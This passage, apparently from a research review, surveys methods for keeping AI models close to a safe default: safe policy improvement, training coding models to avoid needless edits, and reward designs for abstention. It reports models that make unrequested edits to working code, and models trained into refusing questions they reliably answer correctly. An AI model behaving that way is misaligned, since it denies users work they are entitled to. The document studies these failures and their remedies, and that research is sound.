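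Unlike safe policy improvement, which covers only the final policy, this guarantee covers the whole learning period. It also allows a small loss from the start so that the system can gather evidence that old records may never contain.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) studies online learning in much larger problems, such as playing video games from screen images. The baseline is always the most recent policy. To protect against a worse policy, each update must keep an action's new probability between 2 − *C* and *C* times its old one. With *C* = 1.1, an action that the policy took 10% of the time can move to between 9% and 11%. The paper proves that such updates never lower the policy's value if the number of states is finite and the learner knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average.

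Real learners have only estimates, so Delgrange and colleagues train a world model, a neural network that predicts what each action will lead to. A second theorem guarantees that the real improvement is at least the improvement in the world model minus an error term, which shrinks as the model gets better at predicting recent experience. The theorem requires *C* to be below 1/γ. With a typical γ of 0.99, one update can raise an action's probability by at most about 1% of its current value.

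The practical method, DeepSPI, builds on PPO (proximal policy optimization), a popular training method that removes the incentive to move probabilities outside a set range. PPO users commonly set that range at 10 or 20% either way, which is much wider than the theorem allows. On 57 Atari games, DeepSPI scored higher overall than both ordinary PPO and a version of PPO that trained a world model without limiting its effect on the policy. These scores show that DeepSPI learns well, but not that each update was safe.

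Limiting each update also works only if new data keep arriving. Under the 10% limit, 17 updates on the same 42 help-line calls could raise B's share from 10% to about half, with no new calls to show whether B works. Nadjahi and colleagues similarly point out that if PPO's limit is reset around each new policy, learning from fixed records ends up at the same policy as ordinary offline learning.

### How far this reaches large language models

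These methods are hard to apply to language models that write word by word. The state is all the text so far, and long texts almost never repeat, so nearly every action would be rare and SPIBB would return the old model unchanged. The helicopter experiment avoided this problem by counting nearby positions, but it is much harder to say when two texts are similar enough for evidence about one to apply to the other.

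Importance sampling is also unreliable for long answers, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply. If a new model is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each word of a recorded 1,000-word answer, that answer gets a weight of about 21,000.

Developers already limit each update when training many language models, using PPO or methods derived from it, often with a penalty for moving away from the original model. These limits control how far the model moves, regardless of how much evidence supports the move. SPIBB's threshold and Soft-SPIBB's budget do take that evidence into account. DeepSPI's theorem doesn't fill the gap, because language-model training often uses no discounting. γ is then 1, and the requirement that *C* be below 1/γ leaves no room for any change.

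The methods fit much better when the policy to improve is a gate around the model. Suppose a gate sorts questions into 20 kinds and decides for each whether to keep the model's first answer or ask for a revision. There are then only 40 combinations of state and action, and no decision affects another, so errors don't build up over many steps. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, about 1,500 graded examples of each combination are enough to keep the slack within 0.1 with 95% confidence, compared with 33 million for the grid.

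The test by Thomas and colleagues is also easier to apply to whole language models than to most policies, because a developer can run the old and new models on the same fresh prompts instead of reweighting old records. The developer would calculate a lower bound on the new model's average score minus the old model's, and keep the old model if that bound is below −ζ. The result would hold only for prompts like those in the test, and only as far as the grader's scores reflect what users need.

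## How can a model be trained to leave things unchanged?

The most direct method is to add training examples that need no change and reward the model for returning them as they are. In one experiment, a small model trained this way left 72% of correct programs unchanged, up from 31%, but fixed slightly fewer bugs. Penalizing large edits also helps, even if every training example contains a bug.

### Do needless edits come from training?

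Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that coding agents edit working code because nearly all their training tasks require a change. The usual way of making such tasks produces this imbalance. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, for example, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model insert bugs into correct programs, then threw out every altered program that still passed its tests, which removed the cases where the right answer was to change nothing.

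*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested the suspicion by training three Qwen models on 5,274 programs, each with a one-line bug. The training used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The models were rewarded only for passing each program's tests. The researchers also had the models debug 1,512 correct programs before and after training. The share returned unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the model with 4 billion parameters, from 36.6% to 30.7% for the one with 9 billion, and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the one with 27 billion.

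The prompt described the code as buggy, which could partly explain why the models edited correct programs. But the gap grew with a different prompt that asked them to check for bugs first and allowed them to return the code unchanged. With that prompt, the 9-billion-parameter model left 71.0% of correct programs unchanged before training and 51.5% after.

This is good evidence that training only on broken programs makes needless edits more common. It doesn't show that such training is the main reason commercial agents make needless edits. The three models already edited most correct programs before the experiment, and nobody knows how much of that came from similar training by their developer.

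The same training on broken programs also made the models break fewer correct ones. The 9-billion-parameter model's conditional harm rate fell from 18.7% to 11.4% because it got better at editing programs without breaking them. The extra edits still take up reviewers' time, and they may change behavior that the tests don't cover.

### Adding examples that need no change

Zhan and colleagues also trained models with 1,055 correct programs added to the training set. On these, the reward was higher for passing the tests and changing few lines, so the best answer was the unchanged program. The 9-billion-parameter model then left 71.8% of the test set's correct programs unchanged and broke 7.9%. It fixed 61.3% of buggy programs, compared with 63.9% without the added examples. Both effects were larger for the 4-billion-parameter model, which broke 7.9% of correct programs instead of 17.8% but fixed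 50.6% of buggy ones instead of 55.1%.

Whether the added examples are worth the tradeoff depends on how often the input program is already correct. If breaking a correct program counts as much as fixing a broken one, the examples help overall once about 31% of the smaller model's inputs are correct, or 43% of the larger model's. If breaking a program counts twice as much as fixing one, the thresholds fall to about 19% and 27%.

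The experiment changed the reward as well as the data, and the change in reward probably mattered a lot. If the reward had depended only on the tests, a needless edit that broke nothing would have earned as much as no edit. The added examples would have discouraged edits that broke something, but not other needless edits.

A training set also needs inputs that look finished but aren't. Without them, a model could learn to leave alone anything that seems roughly right, much as agents in FixedBench often left a bug in place after a bad fix. Zhan and colleagues' buggy programs partly meet this need, because each is one line away from a correct program. The correct examples came from the same set of problems, so a model couldn't tell from the topic which programs needed work.

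RECAP, a method by Luo and colleagues, trains a second model to review proposed fixes, using a more deliberate mix of cases. For every three fixes that work but change too much, the training data include one wrong fix to repair and one good fix to return unchanged. When Zhan and colleagues trained their own version with the 4-billion-parameter model, the average edit shrank from 15.3 lines to 2.9, and the share of bugs fixed rose slightly, from 36.5% to 38.1%. They didn't test whether such a mixture stops a model from mistaking a bad fix for a good one in a whole repository.

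### Scoring outputs against the default

Another idea is to reward a model for how much better its output is than the default. On its own, this changes nothing, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. If a grader scores three edited versions of a paragraph at 6, 7 and 9 and the original at 7, the differences are −1, 0 and +2, and the third version is still the best by the same margin. GRPO already subtracts the group's average score from each attempt, so the default's score cancels out. An exception is when the model also produces the default, as in Kumar and colleagues' training on revised answers, because the model can then affect the default's score.

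A harm weight (*w*) above 1 makes the model more cautious, because an edit then needs better odds of being an improvement. The weight matters because the model has to choose before anyone grades the result. It doesn't change the order of outputs whose scores are already known, since a loss ranks below no change with or without the weight.

The weight *w* on attempts that do worse than the default can also cancel out in training. GRPO usually divides the scores of each group of attempts at a task by their standard deviation, to put easy and hard tasks on the same scale. Suppose the score depends only on whether a program passes its tests. On a correct program, every attempt scores either 0 or −*w*, and the division cancels *w*. On a broken program, no attempt can do worse than the default, so *w* never applies. Setting the weight to 10 would therefore not change the trained model. Skipping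 the division or applying the weight after it avoids this.

### What grammar correction has learned

Researchers in grammar correction have long counted a wrong change as worse than a missed error. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives this as the reason why standard tests put more weight on precision, the share of a system's edits that are right, than on recall, the share of needed edits that it makes. The usual score, F0.5, is

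1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall).

The F0.5 metric favors correctors that edit cautiously, but not ones that make no edits. A corrector with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 0.67, while one with 40% precision and 80% recall scores 0.44. A corrector that changes nothing scores zero on text that contains errors, because it makes no correct edits.

Language models do badly by this standard unless they are trained for it. In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, to correct the grammar in 450 learners' essays. They compared the results with corrections by human experts who had changed as little as possible. The measure was word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, divided by the text's length.

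| Version of the essays | Difference from the experts' version |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.3% |
| Corrector trained to make minimal edits | 9.7% |

GPT-4o-mini's version was twice as far from the experts' as the untouched essays were. Many of its changes were harmless rephrasings that a writer might welcome, so these figures don't measure damage, but they show how much of a writer's own phrasing a model can remove when asked to correct grammar. GPT-4o correctly guessed the writer's native language for 88.9% of the original essays, 84.2% of the minimally edited ones and 64.9% of those GPT-4o-mini had corrected.

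*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* trained the corrector in the table by ordinary fine-tuning, with carefully prepared data and a suitable training schedule. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) instead encourages a large model to over-correct, then trains a smaller model to undo the bad changes. The smaller model takes the original sentence and the over-corrected one as input. It learns which changes to reverse from examples that keep the large model's good changes and undo the bad ones.

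Goto and colleagues use a method that needs no training, in which a model corrects the same sentence several times and only the edits that appear in enough of the versions are kept. A higher threshold leaves fewer but more reliable edits.

### Measuring how much of an edit is unnecessary

To penalize unnecessary changes, a developer needs a way to measure them. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, did this by creating bugs whose smallest fix they already knew. They took 400 short Python functions with working solutions and planted one or two small errors in each, such as replacing < with <=. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests. The smallest fix is to reverse the planted errors, which changes a single token in half the cases and never affects more than two lines.

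Their measure compares the size of the model's edit with the size of this fix. It uses Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Here the units are code tokens, and the count is divided by the length of the longer version, so that *d* runs from 0 to 1. The excess distance is

*d*(model's version, buggy version) − *d*(correct version, buggy version).

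If a function has 100 tokens and the fix changes one, a model that replaces 21 tokens has an excess distance of 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20.

To check this measure against human judgment, three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority preferred one repair, they chose the one with the smaller excess distance 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness to the original code. The measure is less reliable for individual repairs. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a large excess, one reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79, judged 17 to be reasonable alternative fixes, and found the other four unclear.

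Zhu and colleagues tested 50 model setups, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The average excess distance was 0.195, or at least 21 needlessly changed tokens in a function of typical length. One bug needed a one-line fix, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly to handle inputs that no test required. Nearly two-thirds of the repairs with the largest excess added such defensive checks, and about a third changed what the function returned or did.

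Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. It also raised the share of repairs that passed the tests from 81.5% to 83.7%, so it didn't have the drawback that similar prompts had in grammar correction. But the models still differed. GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.157, which is still about twice what Claude Opus 4.7 scored without the instruction.

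### Training models to make smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to make minimal repairs in four ways:

- Fine-tuning on the known minimal fixes.
- Fine-tuning on the model's own repairs. The model tried each problem eight times, and the researchers kept the three smallest repairs that passed.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other. Here it favored the smallest working repair over the largest.
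- Reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.1 minus the excess distance for a working repair and −0.2 for a failed one.

They tested each version on the kinds of bugs it had trained on and on 20 new kinds. To check for side effects, they also ran a test of general coding ability, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

| Training | Repairs that passed, familiar bugs | Repairs that passed, new bugs | Excess distance, new bugs | General coding |
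|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Fine-tuning on own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model fine-tuned on minimal fixes had mostly learned to reverse the particular errors in its training data. Its low excess distance on new bugs was measured only on the 45.8% of repairs that worked. Reinforcement learning gave the best overall results, with small edits on new bugs and no loss of general ability.

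The table doesn't show how well the untrained model repaired programs, but Zhu and colleagues measured this in a second experiment with exactly one bug per program. Reinforcement learning barely changed the share of repairs that passed (74.5% before and 75.3% after), so the model didn't get much better at finding bugs, but the excess fell from 0.089 to 0.024.

Under this reward, a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores less than a failed one, although few users would prefer a broken program to a wordy one that works. Ke and colleagues avoid this with a much weaker penalty. A failed repair scores 0 and a working one scores between 0.95 and 1, depending on its size. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the model's attempts at that program work, so the model learns to fix a bug before it learns to keep the fix small.

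In Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, rewarding only correctness raised the share of working repairs by a 7-billion-parameter model from 57.4% to 68.4%. But the share that both worked and changed no more than the reference fix fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. With the 5% penalty, the two shares were 68.7% and 68.1%, so nearly every working repair was also minimal. Such a small penalty can have such a large effect partly because of the division by spread described above. When every attempt in a group works, their scores differ only because of the size of the change, and the division magnifies that difference.

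A stronger penalty can reduce the share of working repairs. In Python, raising the maximum penalty from 5% to 25% lowered the share from 91.2% to 88.8%. The 80% condition seems to matter less, since removing it lowered the share only to 90.7%.

### Are smaller edits safer edits?

Zhan and colleagues argue that edit size is the wrong thing to reward because it only weakly predicts whether a repair works (the correlation between small edits and passing the tests was about 0.13). Their method, PreciseCoder, rewards edited lines that are necessary. It puts each block of the model's changes into a copy of the program where everything else is already fixed, runs the tests, and finds the smallest number of changed lines the repair needs. Two-thirds of the reward comes from passing the tests and one-third from this check. The table compares the 9-billion-parameter model under each kind of training.

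| Training | Buggy programs fixed | Lines changed | Correct programs left unchanged | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 63.9% | 11.9 | 30.7% | 11.4% |
| Tests and Ke and colleagues' size penalty | 59.3% | 3.5 | 47.0% | 13.5% |
| PreciseCoder | 62.5% | 3.0 | 51.6% | 11.8% |
| Tests, with correct programs added | 61.3% | 5.9 | 71.8% | 7.9% |

The size penalty made the model edit fewer correct programs but break more of them, and the same happened with the 4-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models. A one-character change can ruin a program, so a developer who cares about harm should count the correct programs that the model breaks and not rely on edit size. PreciseCoder broke about as many correct programs as training on tests alone at this size, but fewer at the other two sizes.

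Size is an even worse guide in large projects, where much of what agents add is tests and documentation. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in patched code and found that the tests agents had added caught 68.1% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%. A penalty on total lines would discourage agents from writing those tests.

An alternative to training is to delete unneeded code afterwards. Goel and colleagues tried this by removing every block of code that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's existing tests required. This removed about two-thirds of the unneeded code, but 11% of the patches stopped working. Deleting only debugging leftovers would not be enough, because they made up just 4% of the unneeded code. Agents wrote most of the rest as part of the fix itself.

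### Does caution carry over to other tasks?

Within programming, restraint in editing carries over to some extent between buggy and correct programs. PreciseCoder's training set contained no correct programs, yet training raised the share of correct programs that the 9-billion-parameter model left unchanged from 36.6% to 51.6%. Adding correct programs to the training set also halved the size of the model's edits to buggy ones, although nothing in the reward limited those edits.

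The model often left correct programs unchanged because it ran out of tokens while looking for a bug, not because it had concluded that the program was right. On 99% of the correct programs, it used its whole reasoning allowance of about 16,000 tokens. In the few cases where it stopped early, it left the code alone only 14% of the time. A larger allowance might therefore lead to more needless edits.

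Training a model to make smaller edits in one programming language can also make its edits smaller in another. After training on planted Python bugs, Zhu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model made smaller repairs to real Java bugs, and the excess distance fell from 0.114 to 0.060. The model fixed only about 7% of those bugs both before and after training, so this result is based on few repairs. Ke and colleagues found that training with their size penalty on Python reduced needless edits in Verilog, and that training on Verilog reduced them in Python.

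The evidence is weaker for whole repositories. Zhan and colleagues gave their 27-billion-parameter models projects in which the bug was already fixed, as in FixedBench. The untrained model broke 11.0% of them, the one trained on tests alone broke 13.1%, and PreciseCoder broke 8.9%. This is the order one would hope for, but the differences are small and come from one training run of each kind.

None of these experiments tested whether a model that learns to leave correct code alone also becomes more careful with essays, translations or accounts. The grammar correctors learned restraint from grammar data and the code models learned it from code, so a developer who wants the same restraint in another kind of work will probably need training examples from that work.

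## Why can rewarding abstention teach a model to abstain always?

Training tends to change a model's overall likelihood of answering rather than teach it to decide question by question. If most of the training questions are too hard, the penalties for wrong answers lower that likelihood, and the model stops answering easy questions too. By then it answers so rarely that training has almost no right answers left to reward. In one experiment, after only ten training steps, a model had stopped answering questions that it still got right about 95% of the time when forced to answer.

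A copy-editor could likewise learn never to edit if its developer trained it on mostly correct text with a high harm weight.

### A reward with three values

If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess costs it nothing, so training teaches it to guess. The usual remedy is a three-way reward: +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. (When the default is no answer, this λ does the job of the harm weight *w*. It isn't the harm aversion that Richens and colleagues call λ.)

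A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − λ(1 − *p*) from answering. That is more than zero when

*p* > λ / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 4.5, when it is more than 82% likely. This is Chow's rule with the penalties on a different scale.

Such rewards can work well. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two models with λ = 1 using GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, when it had retrieved documents to read.

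| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The three-way reward more than halved the wrong answers and raised the share of right ones. Without documents, it lowered the share of right answers as well as wrong ones. Averaged over four benchmarks, Llama's wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5% and its right answers from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B, wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9% and right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%.

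Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining, and concluded that zero is best. But they scored the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention is worth half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores higher, about 52 points to 49.

### When models abstain too much

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, with worse results. Abstentions rose from 32.5% to 83.0%, and correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. In a run with a small batch size, the model soon abstained on every question. Every attempt then earned the same reward, and learning stopped because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts.

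*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, where a right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. If the reward for abstaining is *r*, answering has a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
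|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Without the option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. Granite's abstentions rose sharply once the threshold exceeded Granite's average accuracy, and the threshold never exceeded Qwen's. This pattern is suggestive at best, since it comes from only about 100 test questions and eight runs.

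A model should always abstain if it can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones and its average accuracy is below the threshold for answering. This doesn't explain why a model would refuse questions that it reliably gets right.

Training can only reward what a model sometimes does. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, and reinforcement learning alone never made it abstain more. A model that almost never answers may likewise fail to learn to answer more often.

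### How the collapse happens

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out the mechanism mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. In an invented training set, 80% of the questions are hard and the model gets them right 25% of the time, while the other 20% are easy and it gets them right 95% of the time. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −λ, and abstaining earns 0. With λ = 4.5, answering a hard question earns −3.125 on average and answering an easy one earns 0.725. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.145 per question over the whole set, compared with −2.355 for answering everything.

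1. The model first chooses whether to answer. Its probability of answering, *P*, depends on an internal score *v*: *P* = 1 / (1 + e^−*v*).
2. Training moves this score. For a single question, the push on *v* is *P*(1 − *P*) × [expected score for answering − β(*v* − *v*₀)]. The second term comes from the KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a model close to its original version. Here *v*₀ is the original model's score and β is the strength of the penalty.
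3. The questions share part of the gate. Hard questions dominate the average push, so *P* falls for easy questions too.
4. As *P* falls, the factor *P*(1 − *P*) shrinks. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times. The easy questions still push *P* up and the KL penalty still pulls it back, but this factor multiplies both, so neither has much effect.

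The factor appears in the reward term because a model that rarely answers has few chances to learn that answering is rewarded. It appears in the KL penalty because the penalty is averaged over the new model's own outputs, so it gives little weight to answers that the model no longer produces.

The penalty for refusing everything is therefore limited. If the original model answered 88% of the time, the full penalty is β × 2.1. With a typical β of 0.01, that is about 0.02 points, while refusing everything would save about 2.1 points in the example.

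During the collapse, the average reward climbs from about −2.1 towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. A developer who tracked only the reward would miss the problem, so also tracking coverage on easy questions can help.

In the case analyzed, a model collapses into always abstaining only under three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, abstaining must be an action the model can choose during training, and the questions must share a gate whose confidence signal has a limited range. With a separate gate for each question, the model would learn nearly the right threshold. With a shared gate, it can still escape by learning to rely more on its confidence signal, but this can take longer than any realistic training run.

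The first condition is probably common with difficult factual questions. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark came out in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero with λ = 1. But this condition doesn't always lead to collapse. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, Qwen initially answered 30.6% of CRAG questions correctly and 48.1% incorrectly without documents. After training, it answered 24.9% correctly and 8.7% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest.

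### How GRPO can move the threshold

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel λ just as it can cancel a harm weight. Suppose a model now abstains on seven of eight attempts. If it answers wrongly on the eighth, the rewards are one −4.5 and seven zeros, and the wrong answer's rescaled reward is −2.65. If it answers correctly instead, that answer's rescaled reward is +2.65.

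Whatever the value of λ, training now penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, as if λ were 1. The learned threshold therefore falls from 82% to 50%. Training then encourages the model to answer, for example, questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, although the developer chose λ = 4.5 to prevent that.

This happens only while the model answers less than about once per group. Once it answers more often, the penalty pushes it back towards abstaining on these questions, and the answer rate settles at a level that depends on the group size instead of λ. Dropping the division by the standard deviation fixes the threshold, but the model can still collapse into always abstaining. Some training methods discard groups in which every reward is the same and sample new ones. This doesn't help, because the model makes no more progress per attempt.

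### Simulations and experiments

Che and colleagues simulated a model that is 90% accurate on half its questions and 20% accurate on the other half, with λ = 4.5. The table shows the share of questions it would answer in use. The last column is for their remedy, described below.

| How well confidence separates the two kinds | Ideal | Three-way reward | Confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly | 3.5% | 0% | 3.4% |
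| Moderately | 25.9% | 0% | 24.6% |
| Strongly | 46.9% | 0% | 44.2% |

With λ = 1 neither method collapsed, because the model's average chance of being right, 55%, was above the threshold.

They then trained real language models on questions that were four-fifths hard and one-fifth easy. In all three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median probability of answering an easy question fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When the model had to answer, it still got 94 to 97% of these easy questions right, so it hadn't lost the ability to answer them.

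In a control experiment, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse on the easy ones.

In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps and then recovered. By the end, the model answered most of the easy questions again, though the average probability was only 0.65.

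The proofs assume a simple gate or, in a more general version, separate parameters for answers and refusals. They don't cover an ordinary Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, which uses the same parameters for both. The collapse also occurred in experiments with ordinary Transformers, but it may not happen at the predicted speed.

The researchers tested only a training mixture that they had built to make answering everything a losing policy. The model had to choose between two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, before it wrote anything else, so the experiments didn't test refusals in free text. The researchers trained the full models without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the evidence that λ cancels comes from exact calculations and from training a four-parameter gate on top of a frozen model.

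### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose takes abstention out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns

α × [answer is right] + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where the bracket and *Y* are both 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is a proper scoring rule, which means that the expected score is highest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right. For a 70% chance, the average penalty is 0.21 if the model reports 0.7 and 0.25 if it reports 0.9.

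The weight α has to be above 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence scores 0.79 on average, but it could score 1 by giving answers that are certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the first strategy scores 1.39 on average and giving wrong answers with zero confidence still scores 1.

The gate withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), but only once the system is deployed, so a developer can change λ without retraining. During training the model always answers, so it keeps getting a signal to learn from.

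On the same mixture of questions, coverage for the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 47% to about 79%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The single 7-billion-parameter run ended at 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These figures don't give the error rate among answers that pass the gate, which matters most to a user. The confidence came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state, and the method is still untested with confidence expressed in words.

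### Rewarding abstention only when the model doesn't know

KARL, the method by Gao and colleagues, keeps abstention as an action but varies its reward. The model attempts each question several times. If at least one attempt is right, KARL treats the question as within the model's knowledge, and abstaining gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining gets +1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the data use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so that the model improves its answers before it learns to abstain. The other half use the new reward, as do all the data in the second stage. When the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't bring abstention back.

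| Results on Natural Questions | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

With KARL, both models kept answering, but they made more errors than with the three-way reward. This trade-off is worthwhile for Llama unless a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, and for Qwen only if the harm is less than about three-quarters of the good.

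The reward causes this leniency because one lucky answer in a group is enough to make abstaining look like a mistake. Suppose seven of a group's eight attempts are answers. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the eighth attempt has a higher expected reward from answering than from abstaining if its chance of being right is above about 20%. KARL also has no setting for how serious an error is, which makes it hard to adapt to uses such as medical questions.

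### Adjusting the reward during training

*TIAR* (2026) also varies the reward with difficulty. The three-way reward with λ = 1 fixes the threshold at 50% for every question, so *TIAR* proposes setting the reward for abstention to the loss it avoids minus the gain it gives up. For a model with a chance *p* of being right, this is 1 − 2*p*. The new reward changes how strongly training favors the better choice, but the break-even point is still 50% because answering earns 2*p* − 1. A fixed threshold isn't a flaw if all errors are equally harmful, because harder questions already have a lower *p*.

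*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the success rate below which refusing earns more than answering. Its method is for search agents, which look things up over several steps before answering. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and refusing starts at 1 − *p*^γ, where *p* is the agent's estimated success rate on that question and γ is a "courage" factor. With γ = 1, refusing earns more on average when *p* is below 50%, and with γ = 0.2 only when *p* is below about 25%.

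The reward for refusing then falls when a batch contains more refusals than the success rates predict, down to −1 when the agent refuses everything, and rises when the batch contains too few. The table gives averages over three benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward for refusing | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
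| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |

When about 28% of answers were wrong, the adjusted reward kept roughly 4 points more right answers than the fixed reward. The gap was much smaller when about 20% were wrong.

The adjusted reward's bigger benefit is that it makes training more stable. The agents in the table had already learned to search from 5,000 worked examples. When Zhang and colleagues skipped that step, a fixed reward of just 0.05 led to 99.9% refusals, presumably because an agent that can't yet search well seldom earns anything by trying. With the adjusted reward and γ = 0.2, the same kind of agent got 45.9% right and refused 24.6%. This training used no KL penalty, so a model can collapse into refusing almost everything even without one.

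The method needs a preliminary run to estimate the success rate on each training question. It also gives a higher reward for refusing hard questions, even if those refusals are no more useful to the user, so the reward steers training without measuring how useful a refusal is.

### Stopping partway through an answer

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward for abstaining at the worth of the fallback. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time can take over, and handing over to them loses a tenth of the value of a right answer. The fallback is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 of a right answer, so the gate stops the model's reasoning as soon as its chance of ending with a right answer falls below 50%. This is the earlier rule of comparing *p* with *q* − *c*, applied after every token.

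The researchers train a small network to estimate, from the language model's internal state at each token, the chance that the final answer will be right. They don't retrain the language model, so it can't learn to refuse everything.

Stopping more often leaves fewer but more reliable answers. On competition mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini got 16% right without a gate. When the gate stopped 90% of its attempts, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. But with so few attempts finished, its right answers fell from 16% of all problems to about 6%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method. On easier school problems, where both models started at 87 to 88%, stopping 10% of attempts raised accuracy on the rest to 92%.

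Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the estimates are perfect, the rule does at least as well on average as never stopping and at least as well as always using the fallback. The rule can still stop too soon. Suppose the chance is now 40%, but a few more lines of reasoning will show it to be either 80% or zero, with equal odds. Stopping now earns 0.5. Waiting earns 0.8 half the time and 0.5 the other half, which averages 0.65, minus the penalty for the extra computing. Davidov and colleagues' comparison with fixed stopping points allows for such recoveries, so a gate that waits can sometimes do better than one that stops at the first bad sign.

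## Can a check outside the model guarantee the fallback?

A check outside the model can guarantee the fallback if it never accepts a harmful output, the default is still available when the check rejects an output, and the model cannot bypass the check. Engineers have met these conditions, at least approximately, in some control systems and numerical methods. They are much harder to meet for text and code, where the usual check is a set of tests or another model, and both accept some bad outputs. In one experiment, 22% of one model's code patches that passed the available tests failed hidden tests, as did 33% of another model's.

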